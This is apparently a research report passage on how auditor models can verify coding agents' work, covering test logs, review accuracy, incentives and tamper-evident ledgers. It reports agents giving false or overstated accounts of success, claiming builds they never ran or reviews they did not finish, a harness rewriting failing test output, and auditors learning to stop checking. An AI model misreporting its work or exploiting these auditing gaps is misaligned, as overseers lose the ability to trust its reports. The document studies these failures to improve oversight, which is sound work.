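Timestamps can also show that a saved test report is out of date. If the report is older than the last edit to the source code, it can't describe the final version. But git doesn't store modification times, so a fresh copy of the repository gives every file a new timestamp. The developer can also rewrite a saved report.

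Checking a commit hash normally takes a git command, which an auditor without a shell can't run. The auditor can instead look in git's storage folder for a file named after the commit. But git sometimes packs many commits into one large binary file, so a missing file doesn't prove that the developer invented the hash. A list of commits from the harness would show whether the commit exists. Even if the hash is correct, the tested code may have included edits that the developer hadn't committed.

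An auditor that can only read files can't tell whether a plausible log came from a real run. If the log shows the right commit, every test and a zero exit code, the auditor has nothing else in the files to check it against. The auditor also can't see how many earlier runs failed.

Code can be wrong even when the test log is genuine. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) classified the first passing test run in 893 attempts at software repairs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. In 52% of the attempts, the agent had run the file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, and 72% of those repairs passed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project, 60% passed. An auditor who confirmed that the run took place and covered the right part of the project could therefore still approve a wrong repair more than a quarter of the time.

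### Two cases from AgentLens

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the company Explyt, shows how much an auditor's chances of catching faults depend on what it receives. Coding agents worked on 16 Java tasks, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the full record of every session, including tool calls and their output. In the run with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most common fault in the agent's working habits was unverifiable or overstated validation, which appeared in 13 of the 32 reviews.

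In one of these sessions, the agent claimed success after both the Spotless check for code formatting and the Enforcer check for the project's build rules had failed. The reviewer could see both failures in the session record. An auditor with only the final report and the files would have to apply the formatting and build rules by hand to discover that something was wrong.

In another session, the agent said it had fixed a bug in a comparator, code that decides how to order two items, but the final diff did not contain the fix. Even a text-only auditor would have found this false claim, as long as the harness supplied the recorded diff. The reviews also describe agents that reported a successful build without running one. An auditor may not be able to tell this from the files alone, because a build folder from an earlier version can look much like a new one.

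The problem was clearly common in this run, but the exact share of 13 in 32 means little. It covers a single run of one model, and Podivilov and colleagues have not published a study of how well their model reviewers agree with people. The count also changes with the question the reviewer is asked. GPT-5.4 flagged unreliable validation or reporting in 7 reviews when it judged the final results of the same sessions, and inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported status claims in 16 when it judged how pleasant the agent was to work with.

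### How often agents report false success

Yang and colleagues measured false claims in a larger sample, taking one work report from each of several hundred randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared each report with the record of the session up to that point, and a second verified the labels. They did not count a claim as false merely because the agent had not tested it.

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as checking a payments service before its release. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the record of the agent's tool calls. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the agent had disclosed this in its final report.

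| Study | What counted as false | How the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | People compared 435 reports with session records | 37.2% of reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | An incomplete review that the agent called complete, or whose gap it did not disclose | Tool calls showed what the agent had read, and a model judged the report | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
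| Zhang | Severe misrepresentation of success | A study of 8,600 real sessions, partly from SWE-chat | About 2% of sessions |
| Anthropic | A final report that contradicts what the model did | A classifier flagged only clear cases in training episodes | 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6 |

These rates differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report if even one claim in it was unsupported, while Zhang counted only severe cases, although both used sessions from SWE-chat. Anthropic's classifier is designed to leave out doubtful cases, so its low rates don't show that false reports are rare. The two rates are better evidence of change over time, because they come from the same set of training environments. Smyth and colleagues designed long reviews with evidence spread across many files and warn against applying their rates to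 all agent work.

In the sessions where agents admitted a mistake, only 21 of the 339 claims (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, a share that the figures above don't measure. If this holds more widely, an auditor should worry less about made-up test passes than about real passes that don't support the developer's conclusion. But users may be less likely to notice a false test result than a feature that doesn't work, so the 6.2% could be too low.

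Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* compared agents' final reports with records of their actions and found nine reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted. An auditor can therefore usually accept the developer's list of known gaps and should focus on checking the work the developer says it finished.

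The results from Smyth and colleagues are also relevant to the auditor, whose job closely resembles the tasks they studied. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The auditor's claim to have read the whole change therefore needs checking, just as the developer's claim that all tests pass does. The harness can check it fairly easily, because the auditor's tool calls show which files it opened.

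Session records also make the developer's false claims easier to find. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the record, looking for the kinds of error they had found. It detected 87.0% of the false claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When the same model had the record but only a general request to look for false claims, it detected 59.7%. An auditor with the record and specific questions would clearly do better than one with only the developer's summary, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the developer had run the right tests.

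### Reviewers that repeat every run

An auditor that can run code need not rely on the developer's results. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used such a reviewer to check the tasks in a benchmark of game programming. One agent builds each task's automatic checks, along with correct solutions and deliberately faulty ones. The checks must accept the correct solutions in every scenario and catch each faulty one in at least one scenario. An independent review agent then reruns everything with every scenario and random seed, and confirms that the results are the same. Three people decide whether to admit the task only after the agent has confirmed this.

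Che and colleagues criticise another benchmark, GameCraft-Bench, because the agent under evaluation records and selects the gameplay videos that the judge sees, so failures outside those videos may go unnoticed. A developer that selects its own test logs has the same control over what the auditor sees.

Their results also show that one successful run can prove little. In one task, the agent had to make a character climb low steps from any direction. In the public example, the character approached a step from one side. In a scored scenario, it approached from the opposite side and also met a wall that it should not climb. Across all tasks, agents started the game engine at least once in 99.0% of sessions, but the best combination of model and harness solved only 52.8% of them. In 74.3% of the failed scenarios, the submitted code ran but broke the required rules. In most of these cases, a developer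 could honestly report that the game ran.

Repeating the runs is especially informative in this benchmark because the same code, scenario and seed always give the same result. If a repeated result differs, either the original report is wrong or the wrong version of the code was run. In a project with unreliable tests, the difference might be due to chance, and the auditor would need several runs to tell. An auditor that can only read can ask the developer for another run, but the second log would also come from the developer.

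## How much confidence a sign-off justifies

An auditor that has read the code and a plausible test log can still approve wrong work. Its sign-off is evidence that the work is correct, but how strong that evidence is depends on the developer as well as the auditor. It also depends on how many times the developer may try again and, if there are several auditors, on whether they make the same mistakes.

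### The chance that approved work is correct

Let p be the share of submissions that are correct. Let a be the share of correct submissions that the auditor approves, and let b be its false-approval rate, the share of wrong submissions that it approves.

Take an invented example with 1,000 submissions, p = 0.7, a = 0.95 and b = 0.4. The developer gets 700 submissions right, and the auditor approves 665 of them. It also approves 120 of the 300 wrong ones. Of the 785 approved submissions, 665 are correct, or about 85%. The general formula divides the correct approved work by all approved work:

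```
chance that approved work is correct = pa / (pa + (1 - p)b)
```

Before the audit, each submission had a 70% chance of being correct, and a sign-off raises that to 85%. If the auditor approved only 10% of wrong submissions instead of 40%, a sign-off would raise it to about 96%. Approving every correct submission would raise the 85% by less than one point. Rejecting correct work wastes time, but it affects the confidence a sign-off justifies much less than approving wrong work does.

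The same auditor's approval is weaker evidence that code is correct when the developer is weaker. If only 30% of 1,000 submissions are correct, the auditor approves 285 correct ones and 280 wrong ones, so an approved submission is about as likely to be wrong as right.

If a and b are equal, a sign-off adds no confidence. Some real reviewers come close. At the rates Cuadron and Gupta measured for Claude Opus 4.8, which could run code, an approval would raise a 70% chance to at most 71%.

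### Resubmitting until the auditor approves

Suppose the developer answers each rejection by resubmitting the same work, and the auditor judges it at the same rates each time, regardless of its earlier verdicts. The chance that wrong work fails three rounds in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so 78% of it passes within three rounds, as does almost all the correct work. Out of 1,000 submissions, the auditor approves about 700 correct and 235 wrong ones, and the confidence that approved work is correct falls to about 75%. With enough rounds everything passes, and the sign-off adds nothing to the original 70%.

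Approvals after the first round cause the drop. The work rejected in that round consists of 35 correct and 180 wrong submissions, so a second-round approval is more likely than not to be a mistake.

| Approved in | Developer resubmits the same work | Developer repairs half of the rejected wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 85% | 85% |
| Round 2 | 32% | 77% |
| Round 3 | 4% | 75% |
| Any of the three rounds | 75% | 83% |

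Real repairs change the result because the auditor no longer judges the same work. The last column assumes that between rounds the developer repairs half of the rejected wrong submissions and breaks none of the correct ones. The second round then starts with 125 correct and 90 wrong submissions. After three rounds, the auditor has approved about 815 correct submissions instead of 700. The extra rounds produce more correct work, but an approval in a later round still deserves a little less confidence than one in the first.

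The true figure for later rounds could be lower. The developer repairs what the findings describe, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones the auditor can't detect, and the auditor's false-approval rate goes up. A harness should store the round number with each sign-off, because a person who sees only the final approval can't tell an easy case from a doubtful one. It can also refuse a submission whose recorded diff is unchanged, unless the developer has added new evidence.

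### Requiring a second auditor

A team could instead require two auditors to approve. If their errors are independent, both approve correct work 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of the time and wrong work 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Confidence that approved work is correct rises from 85% to about 93%. But the auditors also reject almost 10% of the correct work in the first round instead of 5%.

Independence here means that when a submission is wrong, one auditor's approval doesn't make the other's more likely. If the two auditors make identical errors, they approve the same 785 submissions, and the second approval justifies no extra confidence.

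Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared its answer with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

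```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × average correlation)
```

For nine judges the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong about 51 of the sentence pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong about fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single judge at 71.8%.

With a correlation of 0.39, two auditors would count as about 1.4 independent ones. In the invented example, they would both approve 25% of the wrong work instead of 16%, and the confidence would be about 89%, assuming the correlation is the same for correct and wrong submissions. The second auditor would still help, but only a little over half as much as if the auditors' errors were independent.

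Judging sentences differs from reviewing code, and some of the shared errors may be defensible answers because people disagree about many of these sentence pairs. But judges also share errors in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges in tests of AI responses amounted to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

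### A different model or a fresh session

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether an auditor model from another company catches errors that a fresh session of the developer's own model would miss. The test used 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work in 900 sessions. The reviewers received the text in their prompts, but GPT-5.4 ran inside Codex, which could also read files in its working folder.

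In the main comparison, the reviewers saw only the finished work, without the original request or the conversation that had produced it. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). But in a comparison covering 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, so the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews isn't clear evidence for using different models.

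The most important errors for a sign-off are those both reviewers miss. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. Both missed 65, perhaps because some errors were hard for both models.

Two fresh sessions of Claude also often found different errors. On average, 52% of the errors that either session found were found by both, compared with 46% for a session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4. So wrong work that one session rejects could well pass a repeat review by the same model.

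On the Python modules, the fresh Claude sessions did better than GPT-5.4. They scored 40.7% on F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match one. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% when it also saw the original request and 29.8% when it didn't. On the tutorials, however, all the reviewers from other companies did better than Claude.

A different model also raises its own false alarms. Reviewer models from other companies produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. According to a keyword search, 136 of these flagged a feature or tool as non-existent, possibly because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. An auditor that can't run the code or look anything up has no way to correct such a mistake.

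The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the run that found 56. The program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Song also has no raw output to check the records of Claude's reviews against. Still, across the available runs, mixed pairs found more of the errors (44.7 to 56.7%) than pairs of Claude reviews did (30.0 to 42.7%).

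Xiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) each review its own drafts and the other's. The text-only reviewers rewrote the drafts instead of judging them. The 116 tasks were medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether the final programs were correct.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
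|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, so review can help even without a second model. Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself and lost 8.6 points when Codex reviewed it. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from another company. But Claude was also the better writer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of which model reviews which from the models' general ability. The difference between Claude reviewing Codex and Codex reviewing Claude was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

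The study has no false-approval rate because it has no verdicts, but its counts set an upper limit. Codex wrote 33 wrong drafts, and Claude's review turned 26 of them into correct programs, so Claude left at most seven (21%) unchanged. At least one of the 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the draft. Claude wrote ten wrong drafts, and each reviewer repaired only three of them.

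Ten drafts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible. A stronger developer makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to find, so both p and b rise. With p = 0.914, b = 0.7 and an assumed a of 0.95, a sign-off would raise the chance that the work is correct from 91.4% to only 93.5%. The auditor might therefore add little even though most approved work is correct.

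### The developer's explanation

Two auditors from different companies can still make the same mistake if both read the developer's note first. The note may anchor them, so that they judge the code against its conclusion instead of reaching their own.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured this effect in security review. They gave eight models the same code with different surrounding text and asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. In one comparison, they told the models that an earlier analysis had found the code either safe or vulnerable. In another, they described the code's author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In a third, they varied the wording of the task, for example between confirming that the code met security standards and looking for threats.

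The models' detection and false-alarm rates differed between the reassuring and alarming versions by an average of 23.5% for the earlier verdict, 18.4% for the author's reputation and 33.2% for the wording of the task. The wording of the auditor's instructions may therefore influence the auditor more than the developer's conclusion does.

An alarming prompt made the models call more code vulnerable without making them better at finding faults. The increase was nearly the same for safe code as for vulnerable code, and the models often failed to identify the actual fault. Reassurance raises both a, the chance that the auditor signs off correct work, and b, the chance that it signs off faulty work. If a confident note raised a from 0.95 to 0.98 and b from 0.4 to 0.6, the confidence in a sign-off would fall from 85% to 79%, even though the auditor would reject less correct work.

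A developer's claim that all tests pass resembles an earlier verdict of "safe", but Shahriar and colleagues did not test such notes. Some models also became more suspicious after reassurance, rather than less. The models had at most ten words to explain each verdict, which may have limited their reasoning. Even so, a harness could easily have the auditor record its findings from the task and the diff before it reads the developer's note. The developer's full session record would give the auditor more evidence, but also more of the developer's reasoning, which could influence it.

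An auditor may also agree out of deference. According to the University of Texas at Austin lecture, a model's helpful tone drifts towards approval, so the lecture's protocol calls for findings, not praise. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, a worker, a verifier and a director handled the work in turn. The later agents could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

The evidence that a fresh session helps is weaker. In Song's main experiment, Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, which was not a significant difference. When Claude reviewed a second time in the original session, its F1 was lower, at 21.7%. Using a fresh session takes little effort and is a sensible precaution, but it may matter less than keeping explicit verdicts away from the auditor.

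A model may also favour its own work, as the GPT models did in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, but this doesn't always happen. The Claude model that labelled Xu and Chen's pilot accepted more of Codex's criticisms of Claude than of Claude's criticisms of Codex. Simple favouritism would produce the opposite result, though the two groups contained different tasks.

### When checking pays

Training can also make an auditor too ready to approve. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe training as a game between an auditor and a solver, which corresponds to the developer. They say an agent has an incentive when training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

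The solver gains something extra from a persuasive wrong answer, because ordinary training can reward answers that merely look right. If an audit exposes the answer, the solver receives a penalty instead of the normal reward. Correct work is the better choice for the solver when

```
chance of an audit × (normal reward - reward after being caught) > gain from a wrong answer
```

The auditor earns a reward for catching a wrong answer, loses something for objecting to a correct one, and pays a cost for every check. If p is again the share of correct work, checking pays when

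```
(1 - p) × reward for a catch - p × loss for a false alarm > cost of a check
```

Suppose the auditor gains 1 point for catching a wrong answer, loses 0.1 for a false alarm and loses 0.12 for each check. If the developer is right 70% of the time, the auditor's expected gain before subtracting the 0.12 is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.23, so checking raises its score. If the developer improves to 90%, that gain falls to 0.01 and checking lowers the auditor's score. The auditor then learns to stop checking, and the developer can gain from wrong answers again.

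The two sides balance when the solver is right 80% of the time, because the auditor then gains nothing by checking more or less. This 80% depends only on the auditor's rewards, so a larger penalty for the solver doesn't change it; the auditor just checks less often at the balance point. Economists already knew this result from work on inspections and called it the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments with people, heavier punishment did reduce inspections, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts.

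In training, the solver and auditor may not settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues used a program that repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards based on the results so far. They tested it with two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either wrote one test that the program should fail if it was wrong or declined to object. The harness ran that test and the benchmark's own tests to determine the rewards.

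On 200 tasks outside the training set, the share of attempts that produced a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards it ended at about 60%, and training the solver alone left it at 62.2%. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining tasks. Declining was usually sensible, because when the researchers forced the solver to attempt those tasks, 86% of its programs were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the solver also gave fewer wrong answers than the version trained with simple fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems overall. The researchers trained each version only once.

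Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time halfway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved and the rewards no longer gave the auditor enough reason to check. But the final solver still produced a wrong program in 59.8% of its attempts on the held-out tasks. A simpler explanation is that, under the reward table, the auditor could lose 1 point for a test that wrongly failed correct code and 2 points for an invalid test, but lost nothing for staying silent about wrong code.

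The auditor's objections did not reliably lead to better programs either. When the researchers passed the objections back for one revision, the solver from the main experiment corrected 10 programs and broke 13. A solver trained with simple fixed rewards corrected 15 and broke 4. The earlier example, which assumed a repair rate of one half and no breakage, may therefore be optimistic.

This auditor could only read code, but its rewards depended on the results of running it, which settled most questions about who was right. When work can't be checked by running it, an auditor still has less reason to look for mistakes as they become rarer, and its rewards also depend on someone's fallible judgement. Agarwal and colleagues show that the deterrent effect of an audit is then proportional to the difference between the chance of condemning wrong work and the chance of condemning correct work.

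If the auditor's own verdict is final, that difference is a − b, or 0.55 in the invented example. Ignoring the solver's chance errors, the auditor would have to check almost twice as often as a perfect one to deter wrong answers equally well. For nine of the ten reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the difference was below 0.1.

Raising the reward for catches is not a safe remedy when the judge that decides what counts as a catch can be wrong. Suppose the judge marks 5% of correct work as wrong. With the point values used above, an auditor that earned more than 4.3 points per catch would gain points on average by objecting to everything, even if the solver never made a mistake.

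These results concern models that adapt during training. If a team buys a developer and an auditor and uses them unchanged, the two won't learn from each other in this way, but their earlier training may already have made the developer too persuasive or the auditor too lenient.

Agarwal and colleagues propose randomly reviewing work that the auditor has passed during training, but they did not test this. A judge examines everything the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, and neither agent knows in advance which work the judge will see. The auditor then can't reliably hide an error by staying silent. Their calculations show that this would still not deter wrong answers if the penalty is too small or the judge too inaccurate.

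A team that uses finished models could borrow the idea to measure how far it can trust its sign-offs. If it thoroughly checked a random tenth of the 785 approvals in the first example, it would expect to find about 12 wrong ones among 78. It could then estimate, without knowing p, a or b, that about 85% of the approvals are correct, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The team should not record the other approvals as verified, because nobody has checked them.

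## Getting execution evidence that does not come from the developer

Thoroughly checking a sample of a team's approvals usually requires someone to run the code. The harness can also supply execution evidence during the audit. In the simplest arrangement, a separate service runs the tests and the auditor still only reads. In the most permissive one, the auditor gets a shell and its own copy of the project.

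| Arrangement | Who runs the code | Who writes the record | What the auditor learns | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runner | A separate service, with fixed commands | The service | How the submitted version did on those tests | The service's settings and the tests |
| Auditor-chosen tests | The same service | The service | How the version did on cases the developer had not seen | The expected results the auditor wrote |
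| Separate ledger | The developer | A process outside the developer's harness | Which commands ran and how they ended | The operator of the ledger, and the developer's choice of commands |
| Attested check | A fixed program on secure hardware | The program, with a signature from the hardware | That this program gave this result for this code | The hardware, and the quality of the check |
| Disposable copy | The auditor | The auditor's harness | What happened in its own runs | That the copy matches the submission |

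### An independent runner

Many projects already have a server that tests every proposed change, which provides most of what an independent runner needs. For an audit, the runner checks out the submitted commit in a fresh environment, runs commands that a person chose in advance, and sends the full output and exit codes directly to the auditor. Because the developer never handles the results, the developer can't report an older run or filter out a failure.

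For the billing fix, the auditor would then know that the whole test suite passed on the commit with the eleven changed lines, but not whether the tests are any good. If one of them wrongly accepts 29 February 2100, the runner still reports a pass.

The developer may also have indirect control over the run. If the fixed command is `make test`, a file in the repository defines that command, and the developer could edit the file so that it runs only three tests. The harness can take the test settings from the starting version, or the auditor can look for changes to them in the recorded diff. The runner also executes unapproved code, so it needs a sandbox without the company's passwords. A single run can't show that a test fails only intermittently.

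Fixed commands are hard to write before anyone has worked out how to set up the project. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that builds test tasks for agents from the histories of software projects, and it divides this work between an agent and a replayer. The agent installs what the project needs and runs the selected tests. It may adapt supporting files, such as test data, but not the tests' own inputs, assertions or expected results. At the end, it reports the command, the exit code and the outcome.

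A judge checks that the agent followed these rules. The replayer then compares the report with the record of the run to make sure it has the command that produced the reported result, not one from an earlier attempt. It then reruns that command. A harness could rerun a developer's tests in the same way. The auditor would learn whether the result is repeatable, but this is weaker evidence than a fixed run of the whole suite because the developer would still have chosen the tests.

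### Tests that the auditor chooses

If an auditor suspects that the payment retry charges customers twice, it needs a test for that fault, and the fixed suite may not have one. The auditor can write the test and give it to the runner instead of the developer. The developer has already submitted its work, so it can't fit the code to the test.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, explain why this timing matters. A developer that works until the visible tests pass is in effect optimising for those tests, which cover only a small part of what the specification requires. They call the resulting error the evaluation gap:

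```
evaluation gap = chance of passing the visible tests - chance of passing the hidden tests
```

Both sets of tests come from the same specification, but the developer never sees the hidden set. If the developer's programs passed the visible tests 95% of the time and the hidden ones 70% of the time, the gap would be 25 percentage points.

Their framework has the auditor write tests in two rounds. The auditor first writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface, without seeing the code, and the harness freezes those tests. This prevents the auditor from copying the developer's misreading of the task. The auditor then reads the code and adds tests aimed at its weak points. It can run these tests but cannot repair anything. When a test fails, the developer receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement the program violated, but not the test itself.

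Sion and April tested the idea on three services that keep track of earlier requests, with 46 planted faults. The developer's original programs were correct, but its own tests missed subtle interactions. An auditor in a fresh context detected significantly more of the faults than the developer's tests did, and also noticed ambiguities in the specification. Using an auditor model from another provider did not improve detection further. The sample was small and the faults were planted, so the study shows that independent tests cover more behaviour, but it doesn't show how many of a developer's real mistakes they would catch.

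The auditor in this framework can run code, but an auditor without that ability could write the same tests and have a separate service run them. This would still let it execute some code indirectly, since a test is a program. Hostile text in the repository could mislead the auditor into submitting a harmful test. To reduce this risk, the harness could let the auditor only choose from existing tests, or only supply new input values for them.

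Tests written after reading a submission seem to find much more than tests written beforehand. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, studied this with a system that looks for faults in work that has already passed a benchmark's tests. One agent compares the work with the task, suspects a fault and writes a test for it. A second agent rejects tests for things the task never asked for. A test counts as proof of a fault, called a witness, if

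```
t checks a requirement of the task
∧ t(reference solution) = pass
∧ t(submission) = fail
```

where `t` is the test and the reference solution is one already known to be correct.

On three benchmarks, this full audit rejected 1,265 submissions. Tests that the system wrote from the task and the reference solution, before seeing any submission, caught 13.4% of them. Yao and colleagues then added tests from detailed audits of up to three submissions per task and ran them on all the others, which raised the share to 72.4%. The comparison somewhat favours these later tests, because the full audit used as the standard also writes its tests after reading a submission. The later tests were no less precise, since the full audit confirmed about half of the rejections in both cases.

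The extra runs are not very expensive. By the study's estimates, a full audit cost about $9 per submission, and the version that reused tests cost about $1.40.

An ordinary auditor has no reference solution to check its tests against, so when a test fails, the mistake may be in the test. Sion and April found such mistakes to be rare, but in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, tests that models wrote from the specification often failed correct code. A failed auditor-chosen test is therefore a good reason for a finding, but the developer should be able to dispute the expected result.

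### A ledger outside the harness

Testing the final version doesn't show what happened earlier. If the developer's tests failed twice before passing, only the session record shows it, and the developer's harness writes that record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who wasn't present can check such a record. They suspected the harness rather than the model it runs, but the question matters to any auditor that relies on session records.

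Some records are incomplete without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected it and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In runs with GPT-5.5, it dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 sessions, and the records still looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

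A common safeguard is to chain the entries of a record with hashes, so that any later change can be detected. The chain does not detect an entry that was false from the start. The researchers made one harness leave the model's reply out of 14 records and add an invented sentence to another 14. All 28 passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

Careful reading isn't a reliable check either. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and showed the altered and original versions to separate reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

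The remedy is a second record, or ledger, written by a process that the harness does not control. It logs every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts in the sandbox, and every file that changes. A script then compares the two records to find items missing from the harness's record and items in that record with no match in the ledger, which were invented or altered.

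The script detected all 28 of the falsified records. In two harder tests, it read one record at a time, without the original version for comparison:

| Test | Omissions found | Changed items found | Invented items found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek V4 | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 1 of 115 |
| 66 altered records from runs with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 84 |

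The second row is better evidence because the researchers set all the rules before the runs. In the first test, they added some exceptions to the rules after reading the records, and without these the script would have flagged 37 clean records.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass, in two rounds of 50 attempts. The original rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text but none of the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A stricter version, which they repaired after the first round, caught all 50 attempts in the second but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

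The process log is especially useful for checking test results. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test's output to a pass before the model saw it. The false result appeared in both the messages and the record, so comparing them did not reveal the change. But the process log held the test process's exit code, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

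An auditor could use such a ledger to count the developer's test runs and see which ones failed. Because the ledger logs each process separately, it should also reveal a failing exit code that a filter hid. But if the harness alters the last output of a session, which never returns to the model, the auditor can check that output only against the exit code in the ledger. A zero exit code would not show, for example, that the run skipped half the tests.

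The auditor must also trust whoever operates the ledger. Dai and colleagues reduced the need for this trust by obtaining the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, which matched the ledger exactly. These copies don't cover the processes in the sandbox, so they wouldn't show whether an operator had changed an exit code. The experiments used only 14 tasks, with runs of at most seven minutes.

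### Checks signed by secure hardware

Sometimes the only available machine belongs to the party being checked, or the code is too secret to send elsewhere. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Through a process called attestation, the processor can sign a report containing a hash that identifies the program it loaded there and the result the program produced.

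Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, uses it to certify checks on code that its owner wants to keep private. A published audit program runs in the sealed area, examines the source code and issues a certificate. The hardware signs a hash of this data:

```
(hash of source code, hash of build settings, hash of private extra input,
 check settings, verdicts)
```

A second program builds the software in a sealed area and certifies which source code produced which executable. An outsider can compare this certificate with the audit program's to confirm that the running software comes from the audited code, without seeing the code or the software. The audit program's checks could include automated tests or a review by a language model. Imamura's prototype only checked a Python script's syntax and ran Bandit, a tool that searches code for security problems without executing it.

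A genuine certificate can still mislead, because a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, just as it could submit a passing third test run after two failures. Imamura proposes that the people who rely on the certificate should specify which checks they require. That prevents the developer from choosing an easy check, but not from repeating a required one until it passes by chance. To prevent that, the harness would have to fix the number of runs or collect every result.

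Attestation also doesn't show whether the check is any good. The hardware can be broken too: an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from current processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and an attacker with such a key can forge certificates. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the machine.

*Attestable Audit* covers automated checks in general, while *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an auditor agent in the sealed area. The agent can list, read and search the files but can't run the code. It answers an outsider's questions with true, false, unsure or error, and the outsider never sees the files. The owner supplies a hash of every file before the audit starts, and the audit stops if a file no longer matches its hash. Both sides sign a running record of what the auditor read.

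Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 research papers, using Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the auditor's model. An agent acting for the outsider broke each larger question into smaller ones and summarized the answers. When the agent had a randomly chosen wrong paper, it always concluded that the code neither implemented the paper nor produced its results. With the right paper, it almost always concluded that the code did both, and the five exceptions seemed justified on inspection.

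The agent's answers were less stable when it judged whether the code was complete and would compile, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Of these 63 answers, 18 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers but kept the code the same. Rowstron considers these borderline cases. A signature would show that the auditor gave a particular answer after reading particular files, but it wouldn't make the auditor's guess about whether the code compiles any more accurate.

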